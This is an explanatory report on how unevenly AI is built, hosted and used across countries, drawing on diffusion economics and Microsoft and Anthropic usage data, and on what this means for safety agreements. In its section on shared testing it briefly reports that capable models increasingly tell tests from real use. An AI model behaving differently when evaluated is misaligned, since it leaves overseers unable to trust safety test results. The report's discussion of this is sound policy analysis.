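# The uneven spread of AI between countries and what it means for international safety agreements

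## What does it mean for AI to spread unevenly, and why might safety agreements depend on it?

The uneven spread of artificial intelligence (AI) refers to differences between countries in who builds AI systems, who holds the hardware that runs them, and how many people use them and how much. AI tools gained more than 1.2 billion users in less than three years, a faster start than the internet or the personal computer had, according to Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the evidence on the most capable systems, estimates that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than a tenth does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

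The most capable AI systems carry risks that cross borders, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Governments have discussed handling these risks together since the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. A safety agreement is a commitment between states to limit, test or report on AI development or use in order to reduce serious harm. A government deciding whether to join one will look at what its own companies and citizens do with AI, which is very different in the United States and the United Arab Emirates.

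### Arrival and depth

Diffusion is the spread of a technology to new users and countries after its invention. Two countries can both have a technology but use very different amounts of it. The United States and India have both had electricity for more than a century, but in 2023 the United States consumed 12.44 megawatt-hours per person and India 1.36, about a ninth as much, according to figures from the energy research group Ember in Wikipedia's *List of countries by electricity consumption*. The difference comes from how many factories, air conditioners and ovens each country has to plug in.

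Economists therefore keep two quantities apart. The adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. Intensity of use is how much a country uses the technology once it has arrived, allowing for its income, compared with a reference group. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *Technology Diffusion*, show how far these two numbers go. They plot electricity production over time, on a logarithmic scale, for the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Kenya. The four curves have much the same shape, steep at first and then flatter. They look like a single curve that somebody has slid to the right where electricity came late and downwards where people use less of it. In its simplest form the curve is

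y = b₁ + b₂t + b₃ ln(t − τ − b₄)

where y is the logarithm of what a country produces with the technology in year t, and τ is the year of invention. The terms b₂ and b₃ describe the technology and are the same everywhere, while b₁ and b₄ vary by country. The adoption lag is b₄: Comin and Mestieri date electricity from 1882, so a country where power first arrived in 1922 has a lag of 40 years. The height of the curve is b₁.

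Height alone would mostly reflect wealth, since richer people buy more of nearly everything, so the fuller version of the model adjusts for income. Suppose one country uses ten times as much electricity per person as another and is five times as rich. In the model, demand rises in proportion to income, so wealth explains a factor of five, and the remaining factor of two is the difference in intensity of use. This example ignores wages, which Comin and Mestieri also correct for because they raise the cost of producing anything. They compare each country with the average of 17 countries they class as Western, including Japan.

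How long AI takes to reach a country may matter less than how many people there can use it. Anyone with a good internet connection can, in principle, open a chatbot the week a company releases it, but many people have no such connection. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, a 2025 survey of where people build and use AI, classes it as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that most of the economy uses and that keeps improving, as with electricity. AI also depends on electricity, the internet and computing, so gaps in access to these older technologies become gaps in access to AI. Microsoft estimates that nearly four billion people still lack the basics for using it.

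Depth of use is harder to see, and neither of the two measures of AI use that recur in the debate captures intensity of use in the economists' sense. The AI user share is Microsoft's estimate of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product (one that creates text, images or other content) in a given period. According to its *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026), Microsoft starts from anonymised data that its own products send back and corrects for each country's mix of devices, internet access and population. Somebody who asked one question in the whole period counts the same as a programmer who has AI working all day. Comin and Mestieri make the same criticism of older diffusion studies, which counted a firm as an adopter whether one employee used the technology or all of them did.

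The AI Usage Index, from the AI company Anthropic, comes closer to measuring volume. It divides a country's share of the use of Claude, Anthropic's model, by its share of the world's working-age population. A country with 4% of Claude use and 2% of the world's working-age people scores 2. But the index covers only one company's product and doesn't adjust for income.

### Builders, holders of compute, and users

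A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so a model at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next. In 2025 Microsoft found that only seven countries had a model among the world's top 200: the United States, China, France, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel. China trailed the United States by less than six months, and Israel, the last of the seven, trailed by 11 months. If China's gap had held, a halt that bound only American developers would have put Chinese developers ahead within six months. This is the clearest reason to include both countries in any agreement about building frontier models.

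Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. The United States and China together host 86% of the world's data-centre capacity, by Microsoft's count. Countries that hold compute usually build models too, but not always. A developer can rent computing power in another country over the internet, and a country can host data centres that a foreign company operates, with chips the country could not have made itself. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, names Nvidia and TSMC as the makers of the chips, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft as the suppliers of the infrastructure. Compute can therefore be assigned to a country in at least two ways, by where it is located or by who owns it, and the difference matters to a government that wants to enforce a rule.

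Countries rank differently for AI use than for AI development. In the first quarter of 2026, the United Arab Emirates had the highest share of people using AI, at 70.1%, while the United States, which leads in inventing it, came 21st with 31.3%, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026). The United States still has far more users in total because its population is roughly thirty times as large. The Emirates had no model in the 2025 top 200, and neither did Singapore, Norway or Ireland, which are also near the top for use. France does well on both. Malawi and Laos have no model on the list either, and their use is low even after Microsoft adjusts for income and internet access. Microsoft's researchers point to language as a reason, since most people there speak languages for which AI developers have little training text.

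Writers on the subject often reduce these differences to a Global North of richer countries and a Global South of poorer ones, though sources draw the line differently. Microsoft averages its user shares over two groups of economies, while Chatham House applies "Global South" more loosely to developing countries. The labels are useful for describing who uses AI, but much less useful for describing who could build a dangerous model, since most of the Global North could not build one either, and China, which could, usually counts as part of the South.

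### What governments could agree to

The most direct commitment would be for governments to cap the computation a developer may use to train a model, counted in floating point operations (single steps of arithmetic), or to allow training above the cap only with agreed safeguards. This would bind the few states whose companies build frontier models, and also any state with large data centres, because a developer who reached the cap at home could rent machines abroad. A country that only uses AI would be affected later, when it missed out on better models. Bengio and colleagues report that gains in capability increasingly come from work after the initial training, including letting a model use more computation on each answer, so a cap on the initial run alone would not limit all progress.

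Under shared testing, governments would examine models for dangerous abilities, before or after release, and pool the results. Nearly all of the burden would fall on the countries where the models are built, whose governments would have to give outsiders access to their companies' most valuable secrets. Chatham House judges that China cannot accept checks that give third parties access to confidential model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) or to training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. Other countries would mostly receive the findings. It is uncertain how useful the findings would be, since Bengio and colleagues also describe models that increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

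Incident reporting means documenting and sharing cases where an AI system failed, or someone misused it, in a potentially harmful way. Countries that use AI heavily matter as much here as countries that build it, because many incidents come to light where people use the systems. The Emirates and Singapore would have plenty to report even if they never trained a frontier model. A country with few users would have little to report, and probably few officials able to recognise an incident. Such a country could meet its reporting duty with little effort and still learn from other countries' reports.

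Rules on release would govern how developers make their models available. The hardest case is the open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. Governments might require tests before a developer publishes the weights, or forbid publication above some level of danger. Such rules would formally bind the states whose companies publish weights, but they would also hurt others, such as a university in a poorer country that relies on free downloads because it cannot pay a foreign company for every query. Release decisions also affect who can build models. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so a company well behind the frontier can copy part of a leader's work once it can query the leader's model.

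All of these commitments need verification, a way for the parties to check that the others are keeping the agreement. They also encourage free riding, in which some benefit from others' restraint without holding back themselves. If the United States and China held back their most dangerous models, people in countries that had signed nothing would be safer too, and a company in one of those countries could use the time to catch up.

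### Whose consent matters

A limit on training AI models would depend mainly on the United States and China, whose consent would cover most of the world's compute and, on the 2025 figures, the strongest models. But how widely countries use AI also affects whether those that build it will accept limits, because a government whose economy relies heavily on AI gives up more by slowing it down. Governments that do not build AI have their own interests too. Chatham House observes that many countries in the Global South put access to AI infrastructure, data and computing power ahead of writing their own rules, and that anxiety about access to frontier technology has made middle powers less willing to support strict governance. A government in that position may well value a supplier's goodwill more than the terms of a treaty, and it may host developers who want to escape one.

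International bodies have little power to force a state to keep a promise about AI, so an agreement needs the consent of the states that could break it. The uneven spread of AI determines which states those are and what each could lose by agreeing. Some commitments need the consent of two governments, others about seven, and a few nearly all. This pattern could make an agreement easier or harder to reach, and it may change too quickly for governments to base an agreement on it.

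## How did electricity, computers and the internet spread between countries?

Earlier technologies offer the best evidence on how quickly gaps between countries close. Electricity, the personal computer (PC) and the internet all started in a few rich countries. Electricity took decades to reach most other countries, while the internet took a few years. But poorer countries kept using all three much less than expected for their incomes. Most of what economists know about this comes from one line of research by Diego Comin, Bart Hobijn and Martí Mestieri, so these findings depend heavily on how reliable their method is.

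### Two numbers from one curve

Economists used to study diffusion by counting adopters. In 1957 Zvi Griliches plotted the share of American corn land planted with hybrid seed each year and found an S-shaped curve that rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off. Such curves require records of who adopted what and when, which few countries keep. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) used national totals instead, such as the kilowatt-hours a country generates or the number of computers it has. *The CHAT Dataset* (Comin and Hobijn, 2009) describes their data, which cover more than 100 technologies in over 150 countries since 1800.

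A country's total use of a technology also depends on how much each adopter uses it. In the nineteenth century, both India and Massachusetts had mechanical cotton spindles, but the number each worker tended differed greatly. The economic historian Gregory Clark traced much of the difference in productivity to this gap in spindles per worker. A count of mills with spindles would not show how many each worker tended.

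Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, a paper that a journal published in 2018, took 25 technologies and 139 countries from this collection. They kept technologies with data for both rich and poor countries that went back to the early years of use. To each pair of country and technology they fitted the income-adjusted version of the curve from the previous section:

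y = b₀ + b₁ + Y + b₂t + b₃[0.3 ln(t − τ − b₄) − 0.7(Y − L)]

The symbols from the simpler curve keep their meaning. Y is the logarithm of national income and L is the logarithm of population, so Y adjusts for income, and Y − L, the logarithm of income per person, adjusts for wages. The term b₀ varies by decade, separately for Western and other countries, and accounts for whatever moves all technologies up or down together.

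Comin and Mestieri estimate the shared slopes b₂ and b₃ from the United States, the United Kingdom and France, which have the longest and probably the most accurate records, and then apply them to all other countries. Germany replaces one of the three for railways and tractors. This leaves two unknowns for each country and technology.

The lag b₄ appears only inside the logarithm, so the researchers have to estimate it from how the curve bends. Suppose a technology arrived in one country five years ago. Over the next year, t − τ − b₄ goes from 5 to 6, and its logarithm rises by 0.18. If the technology arrived 50 years ago, going from 50 to 51 adds only 0.02. Growth in use therefore slows sharply in the early years and hardly at all later on. Researchers can use the rate of slowing to work out roughly when growth began, even if nobody kept records from the first year. Comin and Hobijn explain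 the bend by treating a technology as a stream of improved versions, each of which adds less to a country that already uses many.

Once the logarithm has flattened out, two countries with the same income differ only in the height b₁. Comin and Mestieri convert b₁ into intensity of use by subtracting the Western average and dividing by b₃. They also add a small correction for late adoption, because latecomers work with older versions of a technology and would otherwise seem to use it less than they do. The correction is about 0.14 on the logarithmic scale for a country 40 years behind the West.

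Comin and Hobijn date the arrival of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The first three estimates fall in that order because American tonnage was already growing slowly early in the data, while Argentina's was growing faster and Japan's faster still. Japan started later than Argentina but ended up with more shipping, so its curve is further to the right and also higher. The model fits Japan poorly because it has no term for the Second World War, which destroyed most of the Japanese merchant fleet.

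Countries also lagged behind in different ways with ships and computers. In a draft of the same study, Comin and Mestieri Ferrer (2013) found that Indonesia's curve for ships lagged Britain's by 131 years, while Vietnam's curve for PCs lagged America's by only 11 years. The vertical gap between the curves was smaller for ships, at 0.9 (roughly a factor of 2.5), than for PCs, at 1.6 (roughly a factor of five).

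### The three technologies compared

The table gives Comin and Mestieri's 2017 estimates for electricity, PCs and the internet. The percentages are the logarithms converted to ordinary proportions, so −0.74 becomes 48%.

| Technology and invention date | Countries | Average adoption lag | Lag, 10th to 90th percentile | Average log intensity | Share of Western level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity (1882) | 75 | 47 years | 16 to 71 years | −0.74 | 48% |
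| PCs (1973) | 62 | 14 years | 11 to 17 years | −0.59 | 55% |
| Internet (1983) | 42 | 6 years | 3 to 9 years | −0.76 | 47% |

The percentiles imply arrival dates from 1898 to 1953 for electricity, 1984 to 1990 for PCs, and 1986 to 1992 for the internet. The gap between early and late countries fell from 55 years for electricity to six years for both PCs and the internet.

The lags depend on what counts as the invention. Comin and Hobijn date electricity from the first commercial power station (on Pearl Street in New York), PCs from the first computer with a microprocessor, and the internet from the introduction of its common protocol, TCP/IP. Dating the internet from 1969, with the American research network ARPANET, would lengthen every country's lag by 14 years but would not change the six-year spread, which is more useful for comparing countries.

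"Intensity" also means something different in each row. The electricity data measure consumption in kilowatt-hours, the PC data count machines, and the internet data count people with access, whether they check email once a week or work online all day. The 47% for the internet is therefore closer to a user share than to a volume of use, and may understate the gap in what people do online.

The percentages probably also overstate technology use in poorer countries because the averages include Western countries. Across all 25 technologies, the average log intensity is −0.76, or 47%, which Comin and Mestieri describe at one point as the level in non-Western countries. But 306 of the 1,189 estimates behind it come from Western countries, whose average is zero by construction. Without them, the average is about −1.02, or 36%. The table has the same problem. If each sample includes all 17 Western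 countries, the averages for the rest are about 38% for electricity, 44% for PCs and 28% for the internet, where Western countries make up more of the small sample.

### Lags shrank while gaps in use grew

Comin and Mestieri also find that newer technologies reach countries sooner. In Western countries, the adoption lag shrinks by 0.76% for each year later that a technology was invented, and elsewhere it shrinks by 1.06%. The small difference between these rates compounds over two centuries. On the fitted lines, a technology invented in 1820 took about 37 years to reach a Western country and 79 years to reach another, while one invented in 1983 took 11 and 14 years. This acceleration began before the digital age. In Comin and Hobijn's sample of 15 technologies, the average lag falls by about 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented, at almost the same rate before and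 after 1950.

The gap in intensity of use between Western and other countries is wider for newer technologies. Outside the West, the fitted intensity falls from 55% of the Western level for a technology invented in 1820 to about 24% for one invented in 1983, a decline of 0.50% for each later year of invention. The decline also appears under several changes of method, though the rate varies between 0.37% and 0.89%. However, the year of invention accounts for only 11% of the variation in intensity outside the West.

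The pattern across technologies is less smooth than a rate of 0.50% a year suggests. For the seven oldest technologies, from spindles to nineteenth-century steelmaking, average log intensity lies between −0.19 and −0.46. The telephone (1876) is at −1.09, cars are at −1.31 and harvesters are at −1.44. After that there is no steady decline, and kidney transplants (1954) are at −0.25. The biggest change seems to come in the late nineteenth century, before PCs or the internet existed. Comin and Mestieri considered a single break instead of a gradual trend, but the trend fitted better.

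An earlier study, *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, appears to contradict this. It found that countries' use of a typical technology converges by about 4% a year, which halves a gap in about 17 years, and three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925. Both findings can be true because the studies measure different things. *Five Facts* follows each technology over time, and the gap narrows as use grows quickly in latecomers and levels off in the leading countries. Comin and Mestieri compare the gaps that remain in the long run. Vietnam can catch up quickly on PCs for twenty years and still end up further behind than Indonesia did on ships.

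### Technology and the income gap

The average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri estimate that differences in the diffusion of technology account for about 75% of this widening. They put the trends in adoption lags and intensity of use into a growth model, in which the best available technology improves slowly until 1765, the year of James Watt's steam engine, and then fast enough to support long-run growth of 2% a year. Each group of countries benefits after its own lag and at its own intensity. The simulated gap grows by a factor of 2.95 between 1820 and 2000, which is about 75% of the factor of 3.9 in the historical data.

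Running the simulation with one trend switched off shows when each mattered. Up to 1900, lags and intensity contributed about equally to the income gap. In the twentieth century, shorter lags helped poorer countries catch up, and without the divergence in intensity, the income ratio in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

The 75% estimate was 80% in the 2013 draft and 82% in Comin and Mestieri (2014). It falls to 67%, which is still large, when the model allows demand for technology to rise faster than income, as their own estimates suggest it does. The model also assumes that 25 technologies represent everything invented in two centuries, which nobody can check directly.

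Comin and Mestieri measure how much of the income gap between countries passes through technology, but they leave open what causes the gap. Poor countries may use little technology because they are poor, so Comin and Mestieri remove income from the curve. But if weak courts or bad schools hold back both a country's income and its use of machines, the model will count the whole effect as diffusion. In earlier work, Comin and Hobijn found that differences in timing alone explain at least a quarter of income differences between countries, and Comin and Mestieri (2010), in *An Intensive Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, attributed 44% to intensity.

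### How far to trust the estimates

Only 65% of the estimates pass Comin and Hobijn's own quality checks. An estimate has to be plausible, meaning it doesn't date the technology's arrival before its invention (with some allowance for error), and precise, meaning the lag is statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers give three reasons for failures. Some data are too noisy to show a bend. Some curves bend the wrong way, as in African countries that went through decolonisation or civil war. And some records begin so long after a technology's arrival that they cover only the flat part of the curve.

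These failures are unlikely to be random. Countries with wars, young governments and short statistical records drop out more often, so the remaining sample probably makes the spread of technology look smoother than it was. Comin and Hobijn suspect that the missing data make poor countries' adoption lags look too short on average, because data are most often missing for older and slower-spreading technologies.

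The internet row is the weakest of the three. It covers 42 countries, and the series stop early in the internet's spread; those Comin and Hobijn used end in 2003. Chinn and Fairlie (2010) show how little the internet had spread in much of the world by then. In 2004 Nigeria had 0.68 computers and 1.39 internet users per 100 people, and even Brazil and Mexico had only 12 to 13 users. An estimate of long-run intensity from such data is largely a forecast, because it is based on the first few years in a poorer country and the assumption that the rest of the curve will bend as it did in the United States, Britain and France.

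Comin and Mestieri tested the assumption that countries share a common bend by letting the bend differ between them. They couldn't reject the common value in 94% of cases, but that test is fairly easy to pass with short, noisy series, since almost any value would fit. Still, the lags from the looser model have a correlation above 0.9 with the originals. The correlation for intensity is 0.80, so the estimates of how deeply countries adopt a technology are less reliable than the estimates of when it arrives. This matters for extending the pattern to AI, because AI arrives quickly and the main uncertainty is how deeply countries will adopt it.

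Fink, Menéndez and Raffo of the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, reran the model on 31 technologies in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), adding electric cars, solar and wind power, and three generations of mobile network. For electricity, PCs and the internet, they got average lags of 49, 14 and 6 years and intensities of 46%, 50% and 44%, close to the earlier figures. But they took those series from the same collection, so the match shows little more than that the calculation is repeatable. Only 57% of their estimates passed the checks.

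Fink and colleagues find a new pattern for mobile networks. For technologies invented before 1990, intensity outside the advanced economies falls with the invention date, as Comin and Mestieri found. For 2G, 3G and 4G it rises by 1.2% a year, and the average intensity for 4G is 135% of the advanced-economy level. Fink and colleagues read this as evidence that poorer countries have leapfrogged the landline. However, the data measure how many people live within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. A government can quickly cover a city of ten million with 4G, but the residents may still be unable to afford mobile data. The reversal therefore shows that networks now reach poorer countries quickly, but it is weak evidence of how much people use them. It also rests on only 98 estimates, and 87 of the 110 countries with 2G data failed the checks.

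### The gaps today

The gap in access to electricity has narrowed a lot since the historical series ended. The World Bank and four other agencies report in *Tracking SDG7* (2025) that 92% of the world's people had electricity in 2023, up from 84% in 2010. About 666 million still had none, and 85% of them lived in sub-Saharan Africa. But access figures don't distinguish a household with one bulb from one with an electric oven. The United States still uses nine times as much electricity per person as India, as noted in the previous section, even though nearly all Indians now have a connection.

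Internet access is still very unequal. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications, estimates in *Facts and Figures 2025* that 94% of people in high-income countries were online in 2025, against 23% in low-income countries. About 2.2 billion people worldwide were offline. The 23% figure is still far above Nigeria's 1.39 users per 100 people in 2004, though one country and a whole income group aren't strictly comparable. The share online in rich countries can hardly go any higher, so the gap in users will keep narrowing as long as the share in poorer countries grows. The amount of data people use has no such ceiling, and the ITU estimates that a typical user in a high-income country generates nearly eight times as much mobile data as one in a low-income country.

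This is roughly what we would expect from Comin and Mestieri's two numbers. Forty years after TCP/IP, the internet has arrived everywhere, but people in poorer countries use much less of it. These figures aren't adjusted for income, so part of the eightfold gap is due to richer people buying more data.

*World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) expresses gaps in use in years, which may be easier to grasp. It measures how many years ago the United States used a technology as intensively as another country does now. For example, according to Fink and colleagues, Vietnam in 1994 had as many PCs per person as the United States had in 1980, so it was 14 years behind. This measure combines late arrival with light use, which is why Comin and Mestieri separated them.

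### Why some countries are late or use less

In Comin and Hobijn's data, differences between technologies explain about 66% of the variation in adoption lags, and differences between countries explain about 30%, with some overlap. How early a country adopts technologies relative to others can change. Japan got steamships later than other industrialised countries, but it industrialised after the Meiji restoration of 1868 and had modern steel furnaces five years ahead of its peers. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan often waited longer than sub-Saharan Africa for technologies invented before 1950, but they adopted those invented later about as fast as rich countries did.

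In Comin and Hobijn's model, a firm has to pay a one-off cost to bring a new version of a technology into a country, and it waits until the profit covers the cost. Anything that raises the cost, such as licences or import restrictions, lengthens the wait. Market size doesn't affect the timing, because Comin and Hobijn assume that the cost of entry grows with the market. They chose this assumption partly because it keeps the model's long-run growth steady, so the model is weak evidence that small countries don't wait longer.

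Statistical studies link the spread of technology to schooling and trade. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2006), an early version of their work, covered 19 technologies in 21 countries. It found that where lags in adoption mattered, low schooling and little openness to trade largely determined them. *Cross-Country Technology Diffusion* (Caselli and Coleman, 2001) found much the same for computers. It used countries' computer imports between 1970 and 1990, according to a summary by the NBER, the American research bureau that issued the paper. Imports are a reasonable measure of investment in computers when few countries make their own. Countries bought more computers if their people had more education and if they traded more manufactured goods with the rich countries of the OECD. High investment, secure property rights and a small farming sector also went with more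 computers.

Caselli and Coleman found no separate effect of speaking English or another European language once they allowed for these other factors, which is surprising because most software was in English. The reason may be that the main buyers in that period were firms and governments with educated staff, so the result may not carry over to consumer products. These findings are also correlations across countries. Education could raise demand for computers, or a growing modern economy could raise both education and demand for computers.

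Some obstacles to use are specific to one technology. Cars need roads, and a farmer who can't get a loan won't buy a tractor however much it would save. Comin and Mestieri also allow for interest groups that use political power to limit a technology, as a state telephone company might by keeping out cheaper rivals. In their equations, such obstacles work like a tax on the equipment, so they don't delay the technology's arrival but the country buys less of it. Comin and Mestieri don't try to determine which of these obstacles matters most.

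Comin and Mestieri also can't explain why the gap in intensity of use between rich and poor countries widened. They found no link between how new a technology is and how much capital it requires, so rising installation costs don't seem to be the cause. Whether a technology is general-purpose or makes tradable goods doesn't explain it either. Geography hasn't changed in 200 years, and the quality of institutions has become more similar across countries, which should have narrowed the gap. The cause would have to be a difference between rich and poor countries that grew over the same period, and Comin and Mestieri leave finding it to later research.

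Even in the United States, a rich country, factories took decades to make full use of electricity after it arrived. The economic historian Paul David described this delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Commercial power reached New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors provided a little under 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. The share took about two more decades to reach half.

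A factory of the 1880s had one big steam engine that turned long iron shafts under the ceilings, and leather belts carried the motion down to each machine. Owners built factories with several floors to keep the shafts short, and the whole system had to turn even when only a few machines were working. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor, or used several motors to drive shorter shafts. This saved some fuel but changed little about the building or the work.

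The larger gains came when each machine got its own motor. Without shafts and belts, owners could put up light single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one part of the plant for repairs while the rest kept running. These changes usually required a new factory. Owners with sound old buildings had little reason to scrap them, so expanding industries, which were building anyway, switched sooner. Engineers and architects also had to learn how to design such plants, and electricity had to become cheap enough to make them profitable. Productivity in American manufacturing rose sharply in the 1920s, and David credited electric motors with about half of the speed-up.

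In 1900, an American factory owner could buy an electric motor from a catalogue but had good reasons not to rebuild the factory for it. In a poorer country in the 1950s, an owner faced the same decision with less credit, fewer trained engineers and a less reliable power supply. Each of these disadvantages would reduce how much electricity the country used without delaying its arrival.

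## How unevenly is AI being used today?

Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used a generative AI product in the second quarter of 2026. The share was 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South, according to a summary by the Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์ (2026). The United Arab Emirates led with 73.3%, followed by Singapore with 64.3%, while Thailand had 13.4%. The United States was still 21st, at 33.0%, according to IT之家's Chinese summary, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Microsoft's Global North is the rich industrial countries, including South Korea, Japan, Israel and New Zealand, and its Global South covers most of Africa and Latin America and parts of Asia.

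Roughly two-thirds of the world's AI users live in the South. AI is used by 16.2% of working-age people there, compared with 28.8% in the North, but the South has about four-fifths of the world's working-age people. The world average implies this population share, because it is much closer to the South's average than to the North's.

### Where the user figures come from

*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's method, which covers 147 economies and corrects for devices and internet access. The data come from Microsoft's own products but also show the use of other companies' tools, including a jump after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a popular model in early 2025.

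Suppose 40% of the computer users Microsoft can observe in a country use AI, and half the population is online. If everyone online used AI at the same rate, 20% of the population would be users. But phone owners may use AI more or less than computer owners, so the researchers must also adjust for phone use. In a country where most people go online only by phone, Microsoft observes a small and probably richer part of the population, so the estimate depends heavily on this adjustment. The estimates are therefore likely to be least reliable in poorer countries.

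Estimates of AI use differ by about a factor of two even in the United States. In a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, 54.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 reported using generative AI in August 2025. Microsoft's estimate for the second half of that year was 28.3%. People who answer online surveys may be unusually comfortable with technology, and some may count the AI summaries in a search engine. Microsoft may miss some use on phones. Comparisons between countries are more reliable if the error is about the same everywhere, but that is doubtful for countries where people rely on phones.

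The same surveys show that Americans took up AI faster than the PC or the internet. The 54.6% came just under three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Three years after IBM launched its PC in 1981, 19.7% of Americans used one, and three years after the internet opened to commercial traffic in 1995, 30.1% were online. The three years are counted from when each technology reached the mass market, whereas Comin and Mestieri count from its invention, years earlier. The comparison also favours AI, because people in 2022 could open a chatbot on a device they already owned, while people in 1981 had to buy a computer.

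### Whether the gap is growing

The first three rows of the table come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and the last comes from the Thai summary. Each ratio is one published share divided by another.

| Period | North | South | World | Gap in percentage points | South divided by North |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 15.1% | 9.8 | 0.57 |
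| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 16.3% | 10.6 | 0.57 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 17.8% | 12.1 | 0.56 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 18.8% | 12.6 | 0.56 |

Microsoft describes the gap as widening, which is true in percentage points, but the ratio between the two groups has barely changed because use grew by similar percentages in both over the whole period (26% in the North and 24% in the South). When two unequal numbers grow by the same percentage, the difference between them also grows, as when 20 and 10 become 40 and 20. In the latest quarter, use grew slightly faster in the South (5.2%) than in the North (4.7%), but this could be due to rounding, since Microsoft reports its figures to a tenth of a point.

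Neither measure suits a technology that spreads along an S-shaped curve. Shares can't pass 100%, so the gap in percentage points between two groups grows at first and shrinks later, even if the later group follows the same path a few years behind. A better measure is the odds, the number of users for each non-user. If two groups follow the standard (logistic) S-curve at the same speed from different starting dates, the ratio between their odds stays constant. In early 2025 the North had 0.30 users for each non-user and the South had 0.15, a ratio of 1.97. By the second quarter of 2026 the odds were 0.40 and 0.19, a ratio of 2.09. So the North is probably moving along the curve a little faster, but the two are diverging much less than the gap in points suggests.

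The South is three to four years behind the North, if its growth doesn't slow. It gained 3.1 percentage points in a little over a year. At that pace, it will reach the North's early-2025 level of 22.9% in late 2028. If it instead keeps growing by the same percentage each year, it will get there in the spring of 2028.

About half of the gap in AI use between the North and the South is associated with internet access. Microsoft reports that 90.1% of people in the North are online, compared with 65.7% in the South. Dividing the first-quarter user shares by these numbers gives about 31 AI users for every 100 people online in the North and 23 in the South, which raises the ratio of the South's rate to the North's from 0.56 to 0.77. Counting only people with basic digital skills (70.1% in the North and 48.2% in the South) raises it to 0.81. These calculations are rough, since the user share covers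 ages 15 to 64 and the internet data cover everyone. They are also partly circular, because Microsoft already uses internet access to calculate the user share. Still, Misra and colleagues similarly argue that use among connected people in poorer countries suggests substantial unmet demand.

User share is also strongly correlated with GDP, according to Misra and colleagues, and Microsoft reports that the gap widens among countries with a GDP per person below $20,000. Income, electricity, internet access and schooling all rise together, so a correlation across countries can't show how much each contributes.

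Growth in parts of Asia was also faster than the averages. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the user share rose by 18% across the South, but by 36% in Thailand, 32% in Mongolia, and 31% in both Iran and Laos. South Korea, which Microsoft puts in the North, grew fastest of all, by 43%, and gained another 3.5 percentage points in the following quarter to reach 40.6%.

Microsoft credits much of the Asian growth to models that work better in local languages. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answered 70% of questions correctly in English and about 50% in Japanese on a standard test of general knowledge. GPT-4o narrowed the gap to nine points a year later, and on a harder version of the test in 2025, GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English. Japan's user share rose by about a third over the period and reached 24.7% in the second quarter of 2026.

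AI use in Japan grew as models got better at Japanese, but Japan also introduced national AI policies in the same period, and the models improved in other ways too. Developers have far more Japanese text to train on than Lao text. AI use in Laos grew quickly in percentage terms, but from a low base. Japan's experience is therefore weak evidence about how better models would affect AI use among speakers of small languages.

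### How much people use it

The United States is 21st on Microsoft's list but came sixth on Anthropic's AI Usage Index in September 2025. Anthropic calculated the index from a sample of a million Claude conversations during one week in August 2025. Israel scored 7.0, Singapore 4.6 and the United States 3.6, while India scored 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. The average working-age American therefore used Claude about 13 times as much as the average working-age Indian.

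This gap is far wider than the one between the North and the South in Microsoft's head count, which is less than a factor of two. Some of the difference comes from comparing two countries instead of two large groups. Some probably reflects real differences in volume, since one programmer can generate as much use as hundreds of people who ask an occasional question. The rest may be specific to Claude, which is popular with programmers and which Anthropic doesn't offer in China or Russia. A country where most people prefer ChatGPT or Google's Gemini will have a low score however much AI its people use.

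Anthropic found that a country with 1% more GDP per person tended to use about 0.7% more Claude per person. At that rate, a country twice as rich uses about 1.6 times as much, and a country ten times as rich about five times as much. Because use rises more slowly than income, poorer countries would look better on Comin and Mestieri's intensity of use, which adjusts for income, than they do on the index.

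Anthropic distinguishes between automation, in which a person hands Claude a whole task, and augmentation, in which the two work back and forth. Automation was more common in countries that use Claude less. This difference remained when Anthropic allowed for the mix of tasks in each country, which matters because programmers often ask for finished code, and coding made up more than half of use in India, against about a third worldwide.

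It is hard to tell whether this is deeper or shallower use. A student who asks for a finished essay and a company that has Claude process its invoices both count as automation. AI users in low-use countries may also be early adopters with unusual habits, and if so, the pattern would change as more people started using AI. The finding is therefore poor evidence that AI is replacing more work in poorer countries.

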